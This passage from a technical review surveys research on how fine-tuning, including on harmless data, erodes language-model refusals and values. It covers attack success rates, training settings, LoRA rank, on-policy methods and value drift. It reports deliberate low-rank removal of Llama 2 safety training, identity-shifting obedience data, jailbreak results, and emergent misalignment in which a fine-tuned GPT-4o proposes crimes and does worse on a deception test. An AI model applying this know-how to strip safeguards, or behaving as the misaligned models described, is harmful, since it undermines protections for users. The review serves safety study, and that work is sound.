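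The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The first method, as they describe it, ranks examples only by their similarity to harmful data, which He and colleagues had already found unreliable. The least similar examples in He and colleagues' one-sided ranking gave an ASR of 53.1%, almost the same as the new result. Their two-sided ranking found 100 examples that left the ASR at 3.8%, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts and judges differed, but the later experiment may not have tested examples that were truly low in conflict.

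Both approaches also score the examples on the original model, but gradients change as the weights move, so an example that is harmless at step 1 may not be at step 15. The experiments are evidence against a few unusual examples causing all the damage, but they don't rule out that ordinary examples come into conflict with refusal during training.

### What remains after the jump

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that the 25 training steps override the model's tendency to refuse without erasing it. The researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next words. On harmful prompts after training, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

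They also copied hidden states from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because that state almost completely determines the next word, so replacing it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. A model that had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests would probably need more examples than that.

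But a model can reach an ASR of 0% by refusing everything. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Llama 3.1 8B refused all 520 harmful requests and all 200 ordinary ones after 300 steps of training on a single fixed refusal. That was far more refusal training than ten examples provide. Still, the multiple-choice tests that *When Safety Routing Breaks* used to check its recovered models would not reveal excessive refusals, so those models also need to be tested on ordinary requests.

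### Passing rises, lasting rises and near stability

The trajectories in *Safety Offset Learning* show that harmless data sets of similar size can lead to very different outcomes. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA in batches of four, usually on 1,000 examples, so an epoch usually took 250 steps. They tested checkpoints on AdvBench and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with a phrase search.

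One data set caused an early rise in compliance that had largely reversed by step 300. With another, compliance fell back only partly. A third caused little change at any point. In longer runs, ordinary Alpaca examples left the attack success rate at 4% after 1,000 steps, while the most damaging of the harmless data sets raised it to 94% and kept it high at later checkpoints.

The researchers attribute the difference to two features of the data. The examples must train the model to answer where it would otherwise have refused, and the model must be unable to fit them by learning a narrow exception. If the model can learn such an exception, refusal elsewhere can survive or return. This fits the results, but it doesn't fully explain why refusals recover when the training objective doesn't reward them, or why harmfulness fell in later epochs of the Canadian tests.

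The 94% also overstates the harm, because it comes from a phrase search. The average harmfulness grade was 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers must have been vague or only mildly harmful. But the loss of refusals was specific to harmful requests. In a similar run on Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 3.0% of ordinary instructions before training and 3.5% after.

The 4% for ordinary Alpaca data is hard to compare with the much higher 75.4% in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which comes from full fine-tuning, another model, other prompts and a language-model judge. The LoRA results are easier to reconcile, because the stable 1,000-step run may have stopped before the slow rise became visible. It processed 4,000 examples, counting repeats. That paper's short LoRA run processed 500 and ended at 2.4%, and its long one processed 25,000 and ended at 44.8%.

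School mathematics problems from GSM8k give equally scattered results:

| Study | Model and training | ASR or harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Offset Learning* | Llama 3.2 3B, 1,000 problems | 3% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 6.9% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 34% to 39% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, full fine-tuning on 100 random problems | 41.0% |

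The middle two rows use the same model, adapter type and data source, but their figures differ by a factor of about five. Differences in prompts and judges explain an unknown share of that gap. It would be a mistake to quote any one of these numbers as the effect of mathematics training on safety.

### Why missing knowledge returns more slowly

Training can undo a refusal quickly because the model is already able to comply. If it lacks the knowledge that a harmful answer requires, further training has to supply it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long that takes. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text about biology with possible uses in weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the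 removed topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safeguards for open models, which developers add after pretraining, consistently fail within several hundred steps.

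The contrast was even clearer when the team trained the models on harmless data from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards they compared, adds adapters that disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working, even though WikiText is unrelated to the protected topics. The filtered models' scores on those topics didn't change.

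The models in these experiments had no chat training, so they had no refusals to lose. They were scored on biology questions, mostly multiple-choice. But the results help explain why refusals can disappear so quickly. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the odds of refusal are 99 to 1, and training only has to reduce them by a factor of 99 to make compliance equally likely. The model can already give both answers. Its responses to many harmful requests also depend on the same few internal directions, so one change can affect them all, and training on ten examples can alter the answers to hundreds of unrelated requests.

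Facts don't come back this way. Learning one property of a virus doesn't teach a model the others, so the training data has to contain each missing fact or something that implies it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this makes good data a bottleneck, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity collection they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create.

They similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. When they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, the filtering didn't consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. A model can apparently learn to comply from very little data, regardless of what its developers removed from its earlier training data.

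A filtered model can still answer a question if the prompt includes a passage containing the missing information, so a model with access to a search tool might still need to refuse. Ten thousand steps is also not much protection in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more.

### The range of trajectories

The refusal results in the table come from supervised training on requests with fixed answers. The step counts may not hold for reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the model learns from its own answers. That changes which answers each step makes more likely, so the model could lose its refusals faster or more slowly. WikiText training is closer to continued pretraining because it uses plain documents, but the filtered models' stable scores during that training measure knowledge, not refusal.

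Arrows separate the values at the listed steps, and the two rows marked with an asterisk combine separate runs of different lengths.

| Source | Model and training | Steps | Result | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 selected harmless examples, full fine-tuning | 0 → 5 → 25 | ASR 0% → 48.8% → 54.8% | Collapse within a few steps |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks** | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 0 → 25 → 1,250 | ASR 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | Early jump, then a plateau |
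| *When Safety Routing Breaks** | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 0 → about 20 → about 785 | ASR 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | Delayed rise |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B, ten harmful examples, probably ReFT | 0 → 200 → 1,000 | ASR 7% → 17% → 41% | Gradual decline in refusals |
| *Safety Offset Learning* | Llama 3.2 3B, one harmless data set, LoRA | Up to 300 | ASR rises early, then mostly falls back | Loss followed by recovery |
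| *Safety Offset Learning* | Llama 3.2 3B, the most damaging harmless data set, LoRA | 1,000 | ASR 94% | Lasting loss |
| *Safety Offset Learning* | Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary Alpaca examples, LoRA | 1,000 | ASR 4% | Near stability |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered 6.9B models, text on the removed topics | About 10,000 | Substantial resistance remains on tests of knowledge | Slow return of knowledge |

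## Learning rate, batch size and adapter rank

Some of the variation in these trajectories comes from the training settings. Two teams that fine-tune Llama on Dolly may choose different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, and either may use an adapter. They usually choose these settings for the new task, but the settings also affect how large each step is and how far the weights move overall.

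### Step size, noise and a fair comparison

With plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the average gradient of the batch, so doubling η doubles the step. The batch size b affects how noisy the step is. If the gradients of individual examples scatter around their average g by a typical distance σ, the average over b examples differs from g by about σ/√b, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

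The batch size also sets the number of steps. One epoch of N examples takes N/b steps, so the movement along g adds up to about η·(N/b)·|g|. The noise partly cancels from step to step, as in a random walk, and adds up to about

η · √(N/b) · σ/√b = ησ√N / b.

Both totals are proportional to η/b, so at a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size has roughly the same effect as halving the learning rate. This estimate is crude because the gradient changes during training. AdamW also keeps each step near a fixed size however noisy the gradient is, so its noise total shrinks more slowly as the batch grows, in proportion to 1/√b.

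*Gradient accumulation*, which many training recipes list as a separate setting, is a way of getting a large batch on a small machine. It adds up the gradients of several small batches before changing the weights, so ten batches of 16 make one step with a batch of 160.

A lower ASR at a lower learning rate may only mean that the model has learned less. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), supervised runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ forgot less than those at 10⁻⁴, but they didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. A fair test compares how much safety behaviour was lost in runs that improved equally on the task.

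### More forgetting at the same training loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, made this kind of comparison, but measured general ability rather than refusals. They fine-tuned four base models of about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant conversations, at a range of learning rates, and compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. The higher the learning rate, the worse the model did on six tests of general ability.

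Their explanation starts from what happens within a single step. As the step gets longer, the loss falls by less and less for each extra bit of distance, but the model's hidden states keep rotating away from their original directions at a roughly constant rate. A quadratic loss shows the arithmetic. If the curvature along the gradient is h, a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by ηg²(1 − ηh/2). If the internal change is proportional to ηg, the change per unit of loss is proportional to

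1 / [g(1 − ηh/2)].

The factor 1 − ηh/2 is 0.9 when ηh = 0.2 and 0.5 when ηh = 1. At the same gradient, the larger steps therefore change the model's internals 1.8 times as much for the same improvement. At ηh = 2, the step overshoots so far that the loss doesn't fall.

Learning rate and curvature enter the factor only as a product, so a model that starts in a sharply curved region should behave like one trained at a higher learning rate. Rofin and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Later checkpoints were sharper and forgot more when fine-tuned at high learning rates. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant. When its developers began to lower the rate, sharpness climbed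 steeply and forgetting jumped.

This would explain *catastrophic overtraining*, the finding that longer pretraining can give a better base model but a worse fine-tuned one. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the pretraining schedule and sharpness is correlational, and most of their models were small. If refusals follow the same pattern, a learning rate that did little damage to one model might do a lot to its successor, even with identical data.

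### How far tuning alone can go

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the reported damage from benign fine-tuning comes from poor optimisation. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, close to the set-up in the 2023 experiments, and measured an attack success rate of 15.96% on AdvBench by searching the responses for refusal phrases. After they tuned the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, the rate fell to 4.62%. The MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the model with the lower rate wasn't less capable in general.

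The result for Alpaca is weaker. Tuning reduced the ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Other models trained on Dolly started and ended with higher ASRs: Qwen2.5 3B went from 63.46% to 13.27%, and Phi-3 from 49.04% to 18.27%. These are large improvements, but the remaining ASRs are too high to consider the problem solved.

The other tests of the Dolly-trained Llama also show some of what the model lost in tuning. The table includes a LoRA run, which is relevant to the discussion of adapter rank below.

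| Test | Usual settings | Tuned settings | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, ASR | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 57.50% | 48.85% | 44.40% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic replies | 5.66% | 6.37% | 5.66% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts, score | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 |

Nearly half of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, which are disguised to get round refusals, still succeeded after tuning. The score on harmless but complicated prompts fell by almost six points, which suggests that some of the extra refusals were of requests the model should have answered. MT-Bench wouldn't detect that, and it doesn't measure how much the model learned from Dolly, so this comparison holds general ability roughly fixed, but task gain may differ.

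The effect of the number of epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the ASR rose early and stayed high however long training went on. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, longer training brought it down from 15.56% to 8.56%, with no loss on MT-Bench. Qi and colleagues had concluded that the number of epochs makes little difference, but Kim and colleagues think this holds only when the learning rate is high enough for large early steps to take the model out of a "safety basin", a region of weights in which refusals survive. This fall in ASR with longer training resembles the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues found in their five-epoch runs, and is just as hard to explain.

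Two further results limit the argument. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another public instruction set, the ASR was 0% at the usual settings, and with 50,000 examples it was 0.19%. The choice of data made more difference than any tuning on Dolly. They also trained on the ten identity-shifting examples, which raised the ASR to 45.77% at the usual settings but left it at 0% at the tuned ones. Those ten examples are meant to teach obedience, so a model that still refuses everything has probably not learned what they teach. Careful tuning therefore helps developers who want to keep the refusals, but someone who wanted an obedient model would choose other settings.

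### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during training. If θ_t are the weights after step t and θ̄_t is the average, which starts at the original model, then

θ̄_t = m·θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − m)·θ_t,

where m is a number between 0 and 1. With m = 0.25, the averaged Llama had an ASR of 2.70% after Dolly and 3.08% after Alpaca, both lower than tuning alone had achieved. MT-Bench was 4.33 for Dolly, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, and 5.38 for Alpaca, somewhat above it. The method needs no safety data. With m = 0.01 the ASR was 10.19%, and with m = 0.4 it was 0%, but MT-Bench then dropped to 3.29.

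The results are good, but the formula doesn't explain them. The original model's share of the average after t steps is m^t. With m = 0.25, that is about one part in a million after ten steps, and a run on Dolly takes hundreds. An average with so short a memory is nearly identical to the latest weights. If training instead continues from the averaged weights at every step, the formula reduces to

θ̄_t = θ̄_{t−1} − (1 − m)·ηg,

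which is ordinary training with the learning rate cut by a quarter. Neither reading seems enough to bring the ASR down from 16% to 3%.

Pulling the weights back towards the fixed original model at each step would fit the reported results better. If each step adds a displacement u and the pull then multiplies the total by 1 − m, the displacement settles at u(1 − m)/m. That is 99 steps' worth for m = 0.01, 3 for m = 0.25 and 1.5 for m = 0.4, which matches the order of the reported ASRs. It also matches the finding that averaging only every five or ten steps protected the model much less. This is a guess about the implementation, so it is worth checking the code before using the method.

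### Does it help to train on the model's own answers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call these answers *on-policy* data because they come from the model's current behaviour (its "policy"). Fraser and colleagues found that models lost far less safety when trained on their own answers, which gives some reason to think that using on-policy data matters for refusals.

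Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training matters for forgetting in general. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of combinations of settings for each method, and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and retaining older abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all of their performance on six older benchmarks, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

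The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts x from the new task:

E_x [ KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ].

In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, a quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small experiment.

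A small example shows why on-policy training should keep the divergence low. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer A with probability 0.3 and another correct answer B with probability 0.1. Idealised reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and leaves A and B in their old proportions, at 0.75 and 0.25. No other distribution that is always correct is as close to the original, and its divergence from it is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training on a data set that always gives B ends at log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved two and a half times as far. (The theory uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that predicts best, though in the digit experiment both predicted well.)

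On this account, supervised training doesn't have to cause forgetting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the divergence smallest, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

None of their benchmarks tested refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures and also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. This was true even when the supervised training used correct answers written by the original model. Training on new answers that the model wrote at the start of each epoch substantially reduced forgetting.

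### A challenge to the on-policy explanation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of these comparisons and attributed much of the difference to the settings. The table gives their results for Chen and colleagues' set-up. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the change in the average score on the other tests, both in percentage points. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method.

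| Model and new task | Supervised, higher learning rate | Supervised, lower learning rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

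In the first row, changing the learning rate and batch size turned a 33-point loss into a slight gain, and the model also learned more of the new task. Both supervised runs used the same answers, so it's hard to attribute the forgetting to training on answers the model didn't write. Reinforcement learning still preserved old abilities better in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The gentler run in the first row used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, and the harsher one used 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 128, so η/b was about 1.6 times as large in the gentler run. By the rough calculation above, the gentler run could have moved the weights further in total, in many more and smaller steps. It still forgot far less, which fits Rofin and colleagues' argument that long individual steps do extra damage.

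The studies differ on batch size. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches and more gradient accumulation lowered the attack success rate. Joshi and colleagues recommend small batches, because models trained with batches of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger ones, and retained as much, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level where forgetting became severe. The two findings are compatible if small batches are dangerous only when the learning rate is too high for them. Both teams agree that the learning rate should be lowered first.

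The challenge doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, which also varied the supervised learning rate, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and still found that reinforcement learning did better. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Besides Chen and colleagues' set-up, they mainly tested *self-distillation*, a newer on-policy method. The model being trained writes an answer, and a second copy, which can see the correct demonstration, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Self-distillation worked over a wider range of learning rates than ordinary supervised training, so a badly chosen learning rate may do less harm in on-policy training. But self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at high enough learning rates.

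### Safety scores behind a good average

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, tool use and American bar exam questions. They measured retention as the average score across nine categories, two of which concern safety. WildJailbreak tests resistance to disguised harmful requests, and WildGuardTest tests refusal of harmful prompts. For each method, they selected the settings with the highest sum of task gain and retention.

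The average is reassuring for most of these runs, but the results in the two safety categories are less so. The table shows the change in points from the original model, first for supervised training and then for self-distillation.

| Model and new task | Average of nine categories | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | −1.4 / −3.2 | −3.6 / −8.1 | −2.1 / −4.3 |
| 7B, tool use | −2.8 / −2.1 | −3.9 / −5.8 | −3.5 / −2.9 |
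| 7B, bar exam | −9.9 / −5.4 | −10.9 / −9.8 | −12.0 / −6.3 |
| 14B, chemistry | −1.3 / −3.1 | −7.9 / −13.8 | −2.0 / −4.3 |
| 14B, tool use | −1.6 / −2.0 | −6.2 / −9.6 | −1.7 / −2.2 |
| 14B, bar exam | −5.3 / −3.0 | −17.7 / −16.1 | −6.4 / −5.0 |

The WildJailbreak score fell by more than the average in all twelve cases. These losses are large relative to the starting scores, which were only 21.5 (7B) and 32.8 (14B). Supervised training on the bar exam cut both scores by about half. The average understates these losses partly because other abilities improved. In the 14B model, for example, chemistry training raised the coding score by eight points and lowered the WildJailbreak score by about the same amount.

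The claim that supervised fine-tuning "retains about as much" is true of the average but only partly true of safety. On-policy training did not reliably protect safety either. On WildJailbreak, self-distillation lost more than supervised training for chemistry and tool use, and slightly less for the bar exam.

Joshi and colleagues' second way of choosing settings is a forgetting budget. Let Δ_L be the gain on the new task and Δ_R the change in retained abilities. The developer picks a tolerance ε and then chooses the settings λ that

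maximise Δ_L(λ), subject to −Δ_R(λ) ≤ ε.

With an allowed loss of 2 points, supervised training of the 7B model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and self-distillation gained 31.2. On the bar exam, supervised training gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation 8.6. Raising the allowed loss to 3 points increased self-distillation's gain on the bar exam to 18.5 but left supervised training's at 7.3. The benefit of an on-policy method such as self-distillation can therefore depend on how much loss the developer will accept.

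The rule would work for refusals if they had their own budget. The supervised chemistry run's average score falls by 1.4 points, which is within a 2-point budget. If each safety test had its own 2-point budget, the run would exceed both, one of them narrowly.

When Joshi and colleagues chose the chemistry settings by task accuracy alone, supervised training raised accuracy by another 2.2 points but increased forgetting by another 7.1. They looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing old abilities, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved separated runs with severe forgetting from harmless ones. A search that began with the smallest batch and lowered the learning rate whenever the average loss of old abilities exceeded 2 points needed four runs per task, compared with 21 for a full sweep. It found the best settings for two tasks and came within three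 points of the best combined score for the third.

### Changing what the training rewards

Developers can also change the training objective. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks, all with rank-16 adapters, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of two. The researchers measured training progress in tokens and tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt.

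When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on GSM8K, attack success rates were about the same for all training objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. Clear differences appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where plain supervised training and DPO showed the steepest rise under one well-known jailbreak. A developer who compared objectives on a short trial run would have missed these differences.

Two alternatives did better in the long runs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a term to the supervised loss that favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. After 800,000 tokens, it gave an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0% on GSM8K. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model might associate the behaviour with the request. It gave an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. Inoculation prompting might well be the safer of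 the two at equal task gain, since ORPO's ASR was 0.6 points lower but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower.

The evidence for a ranking of objectives is weak. The ORPO and DPO runs also trained on unsafe answers as examples to avoid, which gave them information about safety that the plain supervised runs lacked. On GSM8K, averaged over all budgets and jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 8.5% after supervised training and 11.5% after training with a KL penalty, the highest of the six objectives. This is hard to reconcile with Vennemeyer and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty limits vulnerability. On the other three data sets, the confidence intervals overlap.

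The KL penalty did better on a personality test, where neither it nor ORPO produced a measurable change at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Over the same range, supervised training made the model more likely to choose answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and inoculation prompting led to about as much drift. An objective that helps a model resist jailbreaks may therefore do nothing to preserve the values the model expresses.

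### Does a lower rank protect refusals?

LoRA with a small rank confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, so it seems likely to do less damage than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman and colleagues, found that when models were trained on programming or mathematics, LoRA at the usual ranks preserved more of their other abilities than full fine-tuning did. But the LoRA models also learned less of the new subject, so this comparison too has the problem of unequal task gain.

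Training that changes a model's weights in only a few directions is enough to remove refusals on purpose. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used low-rank training on harmful data. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and largely kept its general ability.

For benign data, the comparisons mostly favour LoRA. In Kim and colleagues' Dolly runs, the ASR was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with full fine-tuning at the usual settings. Tuning those settings lowered the figure for full fine-tuning to 4.62%, which removed most of LoRA's advantage. Image generators show a similar pattern. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) used only harmless images to fine-tune versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had altered to suppress nudity, violence and other content. For most of the sturdier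 safety methods, suppression survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning, while the weaker methods failed under both.

These studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes the number of trainable weights, the suitable learning rate and the way the correction starts, all at once. They therefore provide little evidence about whether rank 4 is safer than rank 64. Results from Shenfeld and colleagues also cast doubt on the importance of rank. In their experiments, every training method made full-rank changes to the weights, yet the methods differed greatly in how much forgetting they caused, so rank can't explain the difference.

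Comparing two ranks directly is also hard, because of the multiplier α/r. Take a rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and a rank-32 adapter with α = 64:

| | Rank 1, α = 256 | Rank 32, α = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier α/r | 256 | 2 |
| Number of rank-1 pieces | 1 | 32 |
| Expected size of the early correction, for pieces of size u | 256u | 64u |

The rank-1 adapter's multiplier is 128 times the rank-32 adapter's. The rank-32 adapter partly offsets this because its 32 pieces add together, but at the same learning rate the rank-1 adapter still starts with an expected correction four times as large. If the rank-1 adapter eroded safety sooner, it would probably be because it was taking larger steps, but an experimenter who looked only at the ranks might attribute the erosion to low rank.

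The expected early correction is the same size at every rank if α is held constant. Setting α equal to the rank, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did, makes it four times as large at rank 64 as at rank 16.

A clean test of rank would hold the model, data, adapted layers, batch size and α constant. It would try several learning rates at each rank, since the best rate might differ between ranks, and repeat each run with several seeds. It would then compare attack success rates, scored by one judge, at checkpoints with equal task gain. If rank 4 could not match rank 64's gain at any learning rate, the comparison would have to stop at the highest gain both could reach. Neither Kim and colleagues' LoRA result nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues' comparison of two ranks meets these conditions, so neither can show that a smaller rank by itself protects refusals.

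## Changes in expressed values and the onset of broad misalignment

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while the rest of its behaviour gets worse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The user hadn't asked for anything illegal, so a test of refusals wouldn't normally include such a question.

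If further training leads a model to take sides on contested questions, the shift counts as erosion only if the developer wanted the model to stay neutral. For example, a model that used to answer "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" by setting out both sides might now argue for one of them. Neither answer is malicious, and people disagree about which side is right.

Broad misalignment and loss of refusal can each occur without the other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on either secure code or code with hidden security flaws. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

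| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Alignment of open-ended completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The insecure code made the model broadly misaligned but barely affected refusals, so the attack success rate (ASR) could stay flat throughout such a training run. Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case, a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, and was not malicious in general.

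### Stances settle early in supervised training

*Value Drifts* follows a model's stances through training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Bhatia and colleagues drew the questions from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries and left out the purely factual ones. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

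Let v_t(s) be the average probability of stance s on one topic after t steps. *Drift magnitude* is the change over a training stage of T steps:

M(s) = v_T(s) − v_0(s).

*Drift time* measures how early the change came. The researchers find the highest or lowest value that the stance reaches during the stage, and count the steps until it first comes within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme:

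η(s) = (steps needed to reach the interval) / T.

In one study, base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained for three epochs on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and this shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps (a drift time of 0.09). Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points.

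In both cases, the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data. Of the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use these data sets to teach a model to follow instructions, and may not expect them to affect its politics.

A short drift time means little when the change in stance is small. If the stance moves by less than the width of the confidence interval, the model may start inside the interval, and the drift time is then close to zero whatever happens afterwards.

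### Why preference training changed stances less

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two public sets of comparisons, using three methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF and includes a KL penalty. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and has much less effect once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The table shows how support and neutrality changed after training on one of the sets, UltraFeedback.

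| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Preference training usually moved stances less than supervised training did, but the researchers' description of its changes as minimal is too strong. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, about 70% as much as the 38-point shift from supervised training. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

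Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a typical comparison take much the same stance and differ mainly in wording, tone or length. The DPO update shows why this matters. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the weights move in the direction

β · c · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)],

where β is a constant and c is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. If both answers support immigration, the parts of the two gradients that make support more likely mostly cancel. What remains is the difference in style.

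To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO didn't change it, probably because of the KL penalty, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances considerably if the comparisons consistently favour one side.

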